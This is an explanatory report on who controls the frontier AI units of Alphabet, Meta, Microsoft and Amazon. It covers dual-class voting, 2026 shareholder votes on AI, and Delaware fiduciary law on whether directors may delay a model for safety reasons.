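# Frontier AI units inside listed technology companies: who controls them and what duties bind them

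## What are these AI units in law?

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Microsoft AI and Amazon's model-building teams develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Their parent companies, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, are large American technology companies that earn most of their money from other things, such as advertising, software, cloud computing and retail. All four are listed, so the public can buy their shares on a stock exchange. None of the AI units has its own founding document that binds it to a public mission. Ordinary company and securities law governs them, along with regulators' orders, a few recent AI statutes and the companies' own rules.

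The word "frontier" fits some of these units better than others. Google's Gemini models have long been among the leaders. Meta's new lab released Muse Wonder, its first model that Meta calls frontier-class, only in October 2026, according to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026). The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told employees that Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one underneath OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. That claim rests on Microsoft's private tests. Amazon's newest model, Ergo, fell short of the latest closed models even in Amazon's own evaluations, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

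### Companies and their parts

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Shareholders own shares in the company, but the company owns its data centers and models. The shareholders elect a board of directors, which holds the legal power to run the business. The board hires a chief executive and leaves most of the management to that person.

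Alphabet is a fairly typical case on paper. Shareholders elect every director each year and can remove a director with or without cause, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The company nominated ten directors in 2026 and counted seven as independent. The nominees also included the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Alphabet and Google. Boards do much of their supervising in committees, and Alphabet's board added one for risk and compliance in October 2025.

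A company's charter is the founding document it files with the state where it incorporates. (An English company's articles of association do a similar job.) The charter sets out the classes of shares and the votes attached to each, and it can also state a purpose. Directors have to follow the charter, but a mission statement on a website or in an annual report does not bind them in this way.

When one company controls another by holding more than half of its votes, the second company is a subsidiary of the first. Even a "wholly owned" subsidiary, in which no outsider holds any shares, is a separate legal person with its own directors, debts and duties. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, a data company, for $14.3 billion in 2025, according to NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg 'Sidelining' Meta's Highest-Paid Executive*, but a stake of that size does not by itself make Scale a subsidiary. The two companies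 stayed separate, although Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to run its AI lab.

A division is part of a company. It has managers but no directors, and it cannot own a model, sign a contract or be sued. When people say that Microsoft AI released a model, Microsoft is the legal entity that released it. "CEO of Microsoft AI" is a job title, not an office that company law recognizes. Because a division has no legal existence of its own, the parent's management can merge, split or close it, normally without a shareholder vote or an entry in any register.

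### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind comes closest of these AI units to being a company, but "Google DeepMind" is an operating name that does not match the underlying company. Pichai created the organization in April 2023 by combining DeepMind, a London laboratory Google had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, a research group inside Google.

The London laboratory has a legal person behind it, DeepMind Technologies Limited, an English company. Companies House, the UK's register of companies, lists another English company, DeepMind Holdings Limited, as holding at least 75 percent of the votes and the right to appoint and remove directors. Until November 2019 it listed Alphabet, a Delaware corporation, instead. The change need not mean that Alphabet gave up any control. The register records the nearest qualifying company in a chain of ownership, so an English holding company between Alphabet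 and the laboratory would replace Alphabet in the entry even if Alphabet kept the same control. "75 percent or more" is the register's top band, so it does not imply that there are outside shareholders.

Google LLC, a wholly owned subsidiary of Alphabet, is further up the chain. In DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, the directors name Google LLC as an intermediate parent and rely on its written assurance of financial support. So control runs from Alphabet through Google LLC and DeepMind Holdings to DeepMind Technologies, possibly with other companies in between.

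DeepMind Technologies, the English company, sells research and development services to other Alphabet companies, and those companies employ its workforce. It is therefore not simply Google DeepMind under its formal name. Its directors also reported that the 2023 combination with Google Brain "had no impact on the operations of the company". The technology press treated the combination as a merger of two laboratories, but for the English company it was an "internal alignment of priorities". The directors state a mission, "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", in an annual report.

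Pichai put Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, in charge of the combined organization. Hassabis answers to Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. Hassabis was not a director of the English company in 2024, so his authority comes from his job at Google.

### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

As far as outsiders can tell, the other AI units are divisions. The evidence for Amazon includes a message from its chief executive. For Meta and Microsoft, it consists of press accounts and reported memos, which are weaker evidence than a register entry, but all of it supports the same conclusion.

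Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, leads Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, set up the Labs in 2025 to bring the company's AI research and product development together. In March 2026, Meta created a separate applied AI engineering group under Maher Saba, a vice president. Saba reports to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, and his group supplies tools and data for the Labs' models, according to The News International's *Meta builds applied AI organisation to improve model performance*. NDTV took the reorganization as a sign that Zuckerberg was sidelining Wang, and reported that some of Wang's researchers now answered to other executives. Wang still held his post in October, when he appeared beside Zuckerberg on a podcast to explain how they had planned the whole effort.

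Wang very probably reports to Zuckerberg, although the evidence is circumstantial. Zuckerberg recruited him personally and says he asked Wang whether a check for "$100 billion or $200 billion" was going to pay off. Wang reportedly complained to colleagues about Zuckerberg's "tight grip" on the work. Witman also recounts that Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, repeatedly took Wang aside to warn him how bad a failed model would be for the company's finances. Her worry makes sense because the Labs have no balance sheet of their own, so Meta's shareholders bear the loss if the models disappoint. Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026.

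The reporting line is clearer at Microsoft. Suleyman is an executive vice president and chief executive of Microsoft AI, which Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* describes as his division. He reports directly to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*. In an internal memo in March 2026, Nadella moved Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, from Suleyman to other executives who report to Nadella, leaving Suleyman to concentrate on building models. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that Ali Farhadi was leading the company's Superintelligence team by August. Farhadi presumably works under Suleyman, because superintelligence has been Suleyman's remit since March and he was still head of Microsoft AI in October.

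Amazon has reorganized its unit most often. In 2023 Andy Jassy, the chief executive, pushed the company into frontier research. Amazon set up six research groups in an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) organization under Rohit Prasad, according to Mint's *Amazon layoffs*, citing Business Insider. Prasad left in December 2025. In a message to staff that Amazon published, Jassy then said he had asked Peter DeSantis to lead a new organization covering AI models, chips and quantum computing, including "the team we've called 'AGI'".

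More cuts followed in July 2026, when Amazon laid off AGI staff, closed a laboratory within the organization and began retiring most of its flagship Nova models. It moved resources to Frontier Model Research, a group led by the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel. A company spokesperson quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul* said Amazon was still investing in "the next generation of frontier model research". In December DeSantis presented Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters whose weights anyone can download and modify. An analyst quoted in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) said Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone".

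DeSantis's own reporting line is not entirely clear. Jassy appointed him, which suggests that he reports to Jassy. But MarketBeat gives his current title as senior vice president of Amazon Web Services, the cloud business, which has its own chief executive, Matt Garman.

An AI unit can have organizational independence without legal independence, or the reverse. Amazon's AGI organization had its own job grades and pay structure but no legal personality. DeepMind Technologies, by contrast, has legal personality but employs nobody directly.

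| AI unit | Legal status | Parent company | Parent's state of incorporation | Parent's share structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Operating name; covers an English subsidiary, DeepMind Technologies Limited, and teams elsewhere in Google | Alphabet | Delaware | Three classes: A and B vote, with more votes per B share; C does not vote |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Division | Meta | Delaware | Two classes, with more votes per B share |
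| Microsoft AI | Division | Microsoft | Washington | One class of common stock, one vote per share |
| Amazon's AGI organization, now part of DeSantis's group | Division | Amazon | Delaware | One class of common stock, one vote per share |

The states of incorporation come from the parent companies' annual reports for 2024. The law of that state governs the duties directors owe and how shareholders can enforce them. A company can change its state of incorporation if its shareholders agree, as Tesla did in 2024 when it moved from Delaware to Texas. The last column matters because Alphabet and Meta have dual-class shares, where one class, usually held by founders, carries more votes per share than another.

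### What can constrain a unit without a charter

OpenAI and Anthropic each run their business through a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must balance against shareholders' interests. Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. Alphabet's board, by contrast, commits to representing the "best interests of the shareholders as a whole".

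Constraints on the AI units of listed companies have to come from sources other than a mission, and most apply to the parent. Shareholders can vote directors out and submit proposals, although Alphabet recommended voting against every shareholder proposal at its 2026 meeting. Directors owe the company legally enforceable duties of care and loyalty, known as fiduciary duties, and a shareholder can sometimes sue them on the company's behalf. Securities law requires listed companies to disclose certain material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding how to invest or vote. Some parents are also subject to consent orders, which are settlements with a regulator issued as binding orders, so the regulator can seek penalties for a breach.

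AI statutes attach duties to developing or supplying a model, regardless of the developer's charter. The companies' internal rules include AI principles, review bodies and frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous model capabilities to safeguards and release decisions. A company can usually rewrite its own rules, and an outsider generally needs a statute, an order or a misleading statement to investors to enforce them in court.

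## Who can outvote everyone else at the parent company?

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, voting together, can win any ordinary shareholder vote at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg can do so alone at Meta. Each of the three founders owns far less than half of his company but holds shares that carry ten votes each. Nobody can outvote all the other shareholders at Microsoft or Amazon, where every share carries one vote.

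### The arithmetic of dual-class shares

Suppose a company has two kinds of share, one with k votes and the other with a single vote. Let x be the fraction of all shares that carry k votes. Their holders have kx votes for every 1 − x that everyone else has, so they win whenever kx > 1 − x, which rearranges to:

x > 1/(k + 1)

If every share carries one vote, founders need more than half the shares to outvote everyone else. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' shares carry ten votes each, so against outsiders with one vote per share they need only just over one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1 percent. Founders can therefore let outsiders own 90 percent of such a company and still outvote them.

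Non-voting shares lower the threshold further. If a fraction n of all shares is non-voting, the other voting shares make up 1 − n − x of the total, and the threshold falls to (1 − n)/(k + 1). About 45 percent of Alphabet's shares have no vote, so its Class B holders need only 5 percent of the company to outvote everyone else. These thresholds apply when everyone votes. If some ordinary shareholders don't, an even smaller stake is enough.

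### Page and Brin at Alphabet

On April 6, 2026, the date that fixed who could vote at that year's annual meeting, Alphabet's shares and votes divided like this:

| Class | Shares (millions) | Votes per share | Portion of all shares | Portion of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,823.7 | 1 | 48.1% | 41.1% |
| B | 835.8 | 10 | 6.9% | 58.9% |
| C | 5,456.3 | 0 | 45.0% | 0% |

Page has 27.4 percent of the votes and Brin has 25.3 percent, according to Alphabet, so together they hold a majority of 52.7 percent. Their Class B shares make up about 6 percent of the company, though they may also own Class C shares, which Alphabet leaves out of its table of voting stock. The largest outside holder in that table, the fund manager BlackRock, has 2.5 percent of the votes.

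Neither founder has a majority alone. If they fell out, the other shareholders would decide between them.

Raising money from the public hardly weakens their position. In June 2026 Alphabet announced an $80 billion stock sale to pay for AI (Bloomberg, *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending*, 2026). Davis Polk's *Alphabet $90 Billion Equity and Equity-Linked Offerings* puts the eventual total at about $90 billion, including a $40 billion program to sell Class A and Class C shares over time. By mid-July Alphabet had 5,868 million Class A shares outstanding (Alphabet, 2026), only 44 million more than in April, and Class B shares still carried 58.7 percent of the votes.

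Alphabet could issue roughly 740 million more Class A shares before Page and Brin lost their joint majority, provided the two keep their own shares. Buyers would pay about $220 billion for that many shares at $298 each, the average price of Class C stock in March. Alphabet also pays its staff in Class C stock, which carries no votes.

### What Alphabet's shareholders voted on

Alphabet's shareholders rejected all ten shareholder proposals put to a vote on June 5, 2026. Four were explicitly about AI. One, from the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, asked for the board's audit committee to formally oversee AI and its risks to human rights. The plan complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committee charters in October 2025. The board replied that all the directors already oversaw AI, with help from the risk and compliance committee and others. The proposal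 got 3.73 percent of the vote.

A proposal to give every share one vote received more support, at 31.10 percent. The sponsors, led by NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan, asked Alphabet to phase out unequal voting, preferably within seven years. The board said the existing structure protects the company from "short-term pressures" and lets it pursue large bets, including AI.

Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so outsiders must estimate how everyone else voted. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a filings-data vendor's analysis, starts with the totals in Alphabet's Form 8-K, the notice a listed company files after a significant event. It then assumes that every Class B share was voted as the board advised, so for a shareholder proposal it subtracts 8.36 billion votes from both the "against" count and the total.

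The 8-K reports 3.85 billion votes for the equal voting proposal and 8.50 billion against. After the subtraction, about 0.15 billion opposing votes remain, and support rises to 95.9 percent. The same calculation puts support for the AI oversight proposal at 11.5 percent.

The vendor describes this method as conservative, but for shareholder proposals any error overstates outside support. The true level would be lower than the estimate if any Class B holder voted for a proposal or didn't vote. Still, even if every Class B holder except Page and Brin had voted for the equal voting proposal, about 74 percent of the Class A votes cast would have supported it. The 95.9 percent estimate corresponds to about two thirds of all Class A shares, because many Class A holders did not vote.

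### Zuckerberg at Meta

Zuckerberg holds about 61 percent of the votes at Meta. He has 3.42 billion votes, according to *Meta AGM Results*, a tally by a blogger who writes as Mr. CorpGov and takes the figure from Meta's proxy statement. According to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the 5.18 billion votes present at the annual meeting on May 27 were 92.19 percent of the total, which implies a total of about 5.62 billion. If nearly all of Zuckerberg's shares are Class B, he owns 13 or 14 percent of the company.

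All ten shareholder proposals at Meta also failed. The blogger's estimates for Meta exclude only Zuckerberg's votes and omit abstentions from the total, while the Alphabet estimates exclude all Class B votes and include abstentions. Counting Meta's abstentions would change the figures below by at most half a percentage point.

| Proposal, 2026 | Support as counted | Estimated support without founder votes |
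|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: assessment of AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: report on water use and AI | 1.50% | 4.6% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.10% | 95.9% |
| Meta: report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
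| Meta: data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Meta: end the dual-class structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |

(For Alphabet, "founder votes" means all of Class B, including the small part that belongs to other people.)

The founders' votes blocked equal voting rights, but every AI proposal would have failed even without those votes. Outside investors clearly want equal votes, but most do not want to use them to demand even a report on AI. The AI proposals concerned data, misinformation, water, chatbots and committee duties. None asked either company to delay a model or stop a training run, which are the kinds of decisions that worry AI safety researchers.

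Founder votes matter for directors as well. John Elkann kept his seat on Meta's board with 82.7 percent support, but that falls to 44.6 percent without Zuckerberg's votes, assuming Zuckerberg voted for him. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* reproduces an investor proposal that Meta publish results by share class from 2027. The proposal failed, although the blogger estimates that 64.7 percent of the votes other than Zuckerberg's were in favor. Both the 44.6 and 64.7 percent figures are estimates because Meta does not publish results by share class.

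### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's largest shareholders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, and none of them is close to a majority. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, is still its executive chair, but he has less than a tenth of the votes. To win a contested vote at either company, management needs the support of investors it does not control.

A small shareholder with a persuasive case can therefore have influence. In 2013 the hedge fund ValueAct, which owned less than 1 percent of Microsoft, was unhappy with the company's direction. Microsoft agreed to offer it a board seat because other investors might well have sided with the fund in a shareholder vote. The same campaign would have had no chance at Meta unless Zuckerberg agreed with it.

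Shareholder proposals on AI have failed even at companies with one vote per share. At Microsoft's meeting in December 2024, roughly 36 percent of the votes supported a proposal for a report on how the company obtains data for AI, close to the estimated outside support for similar proposals at Alphabet and Meta in 2026. Earlier in 2024, a proposal for an AI committee on Amazon's board got about 10 percent, close to what Alphabet's outside shareholders seem to have given a proposal on board oversight of AI. The comparison is rough because the proposals and years differ, but it suggests that abolishing Class B shares would not by itself give a majority to shareholders who are worried about AI.

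### What winning would achieve

Most shareholder proposals are advisory because Delaware law gives the board the power to manage the company. The directors can decline a proposal even after it passes. NorthStar's proposal on equal voting was advisory too. Changing the votes attached to Alphabet's shares would require a charter amendment, which the board has to propose. Delaware law would also give Class B holders a separate vote on an amendment that reduced their rights. Page and Brin own almost 90 percent of Class B, so they would have to agree to give up their control.

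Electing directors has more force, because it determines who runs the company. Alphabet's directors need a majority of the votes present. An incumbent who falls short must offer to resign, but the rest of the board can refuse the resignation, so ordinary investors might defeat a director who then stays on. Page and Brin can remove directors outright. Owning shares doesn't entitle them to order Google DeepMind to withhold a model, but they can replace the people who refuse to give that order. Zuckerberg can give a similar order at Meta himself, because he is its chief executive.

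Companies can also keep shareholder proposals off the ballot more easily than before. They used to ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, whether they would object to an exclusion. In November 2025 the staff said they would stop giving a view on most of these requests for the season running to September 2026. A company still had to notify the SEC and the shareholder, but a shareholder who disagreed would generally have to go to court. The staff would still review claims that a proposal was improper under state law. In October, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, had suggested that advisory proposals in general might be improper under Delaware law. If courts accepted that, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon could exclude nearly all of them.

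An older SEC rule already gives founders some influence over what reaches the ballot. A company can leave out a proposal on substantially the same subject as an earlier one if the last vote was within three years and support fell below a minimum. That minimum is 5 percent if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15 percent if twice and 25 percent if three or more times. Foun ​ders' votes count toward the total. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* mistakenly treats the proposal on AI data as safe for 2027. Shareholders have voted on it twice, so the 15 percent minimum applies. It got 12.31 percent in 2025 and 12.21 percent in 2026, so Alphabet could exclude a third attempt. Without the Class B votes, it would have easily passed 15 percent.

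### The argument over founder control

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by the law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, is the best-known defense of founder control. A founder may have a very valuable plan but be unable to prove its value to investors, who might lack the information to judge it or might just disagree with her. If they can dismiss her, they are most likely to do so when the plan looks worst, which could be shortly before it pays off. Control lets her finish the plan, and if she is right, the other shareholders gain too because their shares rise along with hers.

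Goshen and Hamdani argue that a founder can want control for honest reasons, not just to enrich herself at the other shareholders' expense. They accept that some founders will abuse it, and they want the law to police self-dealing while leaving the controller free to pursue the business plan.

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, also law professors, reply in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that even a good case for founder control weakens over time. The best person to run a company when it listed may not be the best twenty years later, especially in a fast-moving industry. A founder can also sell shares without losing control, so her interests diverge from those of other shareholders, and she has little reason to give control up. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that unequal voting should expire after a fixed period, perhaps ten or fifteen years, unless the unaffiliated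 shareholders vote to extend it. Google listed in 2004 and Facebook in 2012, so a ten-year limit would have forced a vote at both companies by now.

Their later paper, *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), concerns what happens when the founder's stake is small. Suppose she owns a fraction a of the company and is considering a decision that would reduce its value by L but bring her a private benefit worth b. She bears only aL of the loss, so she gains whenever b > aL. With a 13.5 percent stake, a founder would come out ahead from a decision that cost the company $10 billion if it was worth more than $1.35 billion to her personally. Other shareholders would pay the remaining $8.65 billion. (Controlling shareholders also owe some legal duties, which limit the crudest forms of self-dealing.)

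### Which way it cuts for AI safety

Bebchuk and Kastiel offer that calculation as a warning, but the private benefit could be almost anything, including a clear conscience. A founder who believed a model was dangerous could hold it back for a year, and other people would bear most of the cost. Investors could complain or sell their shares, but they could not vote the founder out. A chief executive at Microsoft or Amazon who did the same would need the board's continuing support, and the directors would need the support of investors who could see competitors taking the company's customers. Goshen and Hamdani's argument applies here because the benefit of preventing an accident is very hard to prove to shareholders.

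Voting control also makes it easier for a founder to rush in order to be first. Zuckerberg said on a podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in moving too slowly toward superintelligence. Shareholders would have some means of stopping an executive who held that view without voting control. Meta's other shareholders can't stop Zuckerberg, and the outside directors who might object hold their seats because he votes for them. Alphabet's board defends unequal voting on the grounds that it lets management "take calculated risks", a reason that applies to a rushed release about as well as to a careful delay.

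Founder control makes the outcome depend more on what one or two people believe. Whether that is worse for safety than dispersed ownership depends on what other shareholders would do with more power. The voting record is not encouraging, since about two thirds of outside votes at both Alphabet and Meta went against a report on AI data. Investors also have a much more direct financial reason to resist an expensive delay than to demand one. Microsoft's shareholders seem more likely to revolt over a model released too late than over one released too early, although no vote has tested this.

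## May a board put AI safety ahead of profit?

A board may delay or cancel an AI model, even at great cost, if the directors honestly believe that this will benefit the company in the long run. Under Delaware law, which governs Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, directors may not order a delay for the public's sake if they believe it will leave shareholders worse off. In practice this limit rarely constrains them, because courts seldom scrutinize directors' reasons and a business case for caution is rarely hard to make. The same deference protects directors who are warned about a model's risks and proceed with it anyway.

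### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. For a risky model, that would mean reading the safety evaluations and questioning the people who ran them. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act for the company and its stockholders rather than for themselves or anyone else. Loyalty includes good faith, so a director who deliberately pursues some other goal is disloyal even if she gains nothing.

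Courts use a more lenient test to decide whether directors met these duties. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, distinguishes the standard of conduct, which describes what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which courts apply afterwards. (Travis Laster is a judge of the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company law disputes.) Under the usual standard of review, the business judgment rule, the court presumes that the directors were informed, had no personal stake and acted in good faith. Unless a shareholder can rebut that presumption, the court asks only whether someone could rationally have thought the decision good for the company.

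Courts review some board decisions more strictly. Directors who put up defenses against a takeover must show that their response was reasonable. When a director or controlling shareholder stands on both sides of a deal, the defendants may have to prove that the deal was entirely fair. Releasing or delaying a model is normally neither a takeover defense nor a deal of this kind, so the business judgment rule would apply.

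Careless directors also have protection from damages. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting. The state's legislature responded by letting companies add an exculpation clause to their charters, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Meta's charter has one. Such a clause does not cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of law, and it does not prevent a court from blocking a decision.

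### What craigslist owed eBay

The best-known modern case on what counts as a company's interests involved craigslist, the classified advertising site. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, together owned 71.6 percent of the shares, and eBay owned the rest. Most ads were free, and the two men regarded the site as a public service.

After eBay launched a competing site, Newmark and Buckmaster took three steps against eBay in January 2008. They staggered board elections so that eBay could no longer elect one of the three directors with its own votes. They offered shareholders one new share for every five shares on which they gave craigslist a right of first refusal. eBay declined, and its stake fell from 28.4 to 24.9 percent. They also adopted a poison pill, which would let shareholders buy new stock for almost nothing if eBay or one of the two men acquired slightly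 more of the company.

Newmark and Buckmaster defended the pill as protection for craigslist's mission. They said that after their deaths, eBay might buy shares from their heirs and try to make more money from the site. In an opinion published online by the Delaware Courts, Chancellor William Chandler found no proper corporate purpose in this defense. He wrote that directors can promote other people's interests, but that doing so "must lead at some point to value for stockholders". *Court of Chancery Rescinds craigslist's Poison Pill and Right of First Refusal* (Brady, 2010) reports that he canceled the pill and the new shares but kept the staggered board. Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* explains that the staggered board had a sound business reason, because it kept a competitor from choosing a director who would see confidential information.

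Chandler also wrote that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for stockholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) reports that many commentators took the ruling as decisive proof that the law allows a for-profit company no other objective.

That reading goes further than the facts of the case. A majority had used a poison pill, a takeover defense, against the only other shareholder, so Chandler applied a stricter test than he would have to an ordinary business decision. None of eBay's seven claims challenged craigslist's practice of giving away most of its ads, which probably cost eBay far more than the pill did. Chandler accepted that under the business judgment rule a court will not question rational judgments about how charity, higher wages or a particular culture might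 help a company.

The legal scholar Lynn Stout had argued more broadly in *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (2008) that although judges sometimes declare that companies exist for their shareholders' profit, the business judgment rule leaves directors free to pursue other goals. Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, disagreed in a 2015 article that Laster quotes. He wrote that directors have wide discretion over means, but stockholder welfare must be their only end. Strine's account is the better guide to what the law requires, but a director who departed from it would probably still win in court, for the reason Stout gives.

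### Why a board can still delay a model

Laster describes directors' duty to shareholders as maximizing the company's value over the long term, because shareholders' capital is permanent and the company can last forever. Directors can therefore accept a bad quarter or year, and they can protect customers, employees or the public if they believe the company will eventually benefit.

Laster writes that directors can and should consider whether their company profoundly harms the economy, because a company that becomes a "pariah" for doing so will not create durable value. An AI company's board could easily apply this reasoning to a dangerous model. An accident might bring ruinous lawsuits and a government ban, and might drive away customers and the researchers needed to build the next model.

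Directors run into legal trouble if they reject every such reason. Suppose the minutes say that a delay will make the company poorer over any period, and that the directors chose it because strangers' lives matter more than shareholders' money. The directors would then have admitted to pursuing an end the law does not allow. They may care about those lives too, as long as they sincerely believe the company will benefit. The rule is therefore hardest on directors who openly sacrifice profit.

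A board that is selling the company for cash has much less freedom. When the cosmetics company Revlon was for sale in 1985, its directors favored a bidder who had promised to support the value of notes the company had issued. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty to the shareholders, who were about to be bought out and so could not benefit later from the company treating its noteholders well.

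### The shareholder who wanted Meta to count other companies' losses

James McRitchie, a well-known sponsor of shareholder proposals, sued Meta's directors in 2022. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that wants investors to look after the whole economy, supported the suit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024). McRitchie's argument would have extended directors' duties to cover much of the harm that AI might do to society.

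He started from the fact that most of Meta's investors are diversified: they own shares in many companies, so their returns depend mainly on the economy as a whole. Suppose a fund owns 1 percent of every listed company, and Meta adopts a practice that earns it $1 billion but costs other listed companies $3 billion. The fund gains $10 million on its Meta shares and loses $30 million on the others. Zuckerberg, whose fortune is mostly in Meta, makes a net gain.

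McRitchie said Meta did this routinely. His complaint cited press reports of internal research which found that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. He also compared the $5 billion that Meta said it spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent buying back its own shares in 2021. He argued that Meta's directors had a conflict of interest because they owned so much Meta stock, and that they should have to prove their decisions were entirely fair.

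The defendants agreed that they ran Meta for the benefit of its shareholders as such and said the law required it, so the dispute was mostly about the law. At this stage Laster had to assume that McRitchie's factual claims were true, but he dismissed the case on April 30, 2024.

His main reason was precedent. No Delaware court had explicitly said that directors owe duties only to investors in their own company, but he found that assumption throughout the case law. Many of the Revlon noteholders were probably also shareholders, yet the directors still could not favor them as noteholders. When a company is sold, courts ask whether its shareholders got a good price, without considering whether they also own stock in the buyer, even though a diversified investor's gain as a seller would be offset by a loss as a buyer. Courts also treat a director's stock as a reason to trust her, since she gains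 when the other shareholders gain.

Laster traced the assumption to an 1832 New York case in which directors had used a coal company's capital to speculate in stocks for themselves. The shareholders had entrusted that capital to one company, so the directors had to look after its value there. They were not responsible for anything else the shareholders owned.

Laster took the policy argument seriously. He said McRitchie's strongest point was that companies have a reason to push costs onto outsiders when they can. But a diversified investor's interests can differ from society's too. Laster cites the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that competing companies could make such an investor richer by producing less and charging more. Someone who owned shares in all four AI parents might want them to slow a dangerous race, but might also want them to stop undercutting each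 other's prices.

Laster also thought Delaware was the wrong place to solve the problem. It is a small state that attracts companies with flexible law, and those that disliked a duty to protect the whole economy could reincorporate elsewhere. He wanted governments to regulate harmful activities directly. Corporate law then supports the regulation. Laster quotes Strine's line that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers", which means directors may not break the law even when the profit exceeds the fine.

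Companies that agree with McRitchie can change their charters. Laster drafted sample clauses, including one that would forbid lines of business that benefit the company at the expense of the economy as a whole. A clause about catastrophic AI risk could presumably work the same way. If Meta's board proposed one, Zuckerberg's votes would normally be enough to pass it. A company could also become a public benefit corporation, the form that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

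Without such a clause, directors need to consider harm to society only to the extent that it also harms the company. If a model might cause $100 billion of damage to strangers and $1 billion to Meta, directors need to consider only the $1 billion. Laster says they need not consider a shareholder's interests as an employee, a customer or a participant in the economy. Strictly, then, even a disaster that injured Meta's shareholders would count only to the extent that it lowered the value of their shares.

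### What a controlling founder owes

Controlling shareholders have duties too, and people who control a company jointly can count as controlling shareholders. Neither Newmark nor Buckmaster owned a majority of craigslist, but Chandler treated them as controllers because they had a written agreement to vote for each other. Zuckerberg controls Meta alone. Page and Brin are a harder case because each has less than a third of Alphabet's votes, and a habit of voting the same way is not an agreement.

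According to Laster, a controller who takes over the board's work has the same duties as a director. A controller who only votes or sells his shares must not harm the company or its other shareholders knowingly or through gross negligence.

If Meta's board voted to delay a model that Zuckerberg wanted to release, he might have to obey as chief executive, but he could replace the directors as a shareholder. Anyone who sued him for replacing them would need evidence that he knowingly harmed Meta or was grossly negligent, and he could answer that he thought falling behind was the greater danger.

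A founder who delays a model for reasons of conscience could face the opposite accusation. Motives other than greed can make a fiduciary disloyal, and Chandler quotes an earlier judge who listed hatred, envy, shame and pride among them. Adding fear of a catastrophe to that list would be a stretch, but a founder who admitted that he was sacrificing Meta's interests to ease his conscience would face the same difficulty as a board that was candid about its motives.

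In March 2025 Delaware changed its rules on controlling shareholders with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which mainly covers their deals with the company. For such a deal to get the benefit of the business judgment rule, a controller used to need approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders. Now either is enough unless the controller is taking the company private, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*.

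Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged SB 21 after Clearway bought assets from its controlling shareholder for $117 million. He argued that the statute unlawfully reduced the Court of Chancery's powers and eliminated shareholders' existing claims, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected his challenge in Rutledge v. Clearway on February 27, 2026. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains that a controller and directors who follow the new procedure are now protected from both damages and court orders over the deal.

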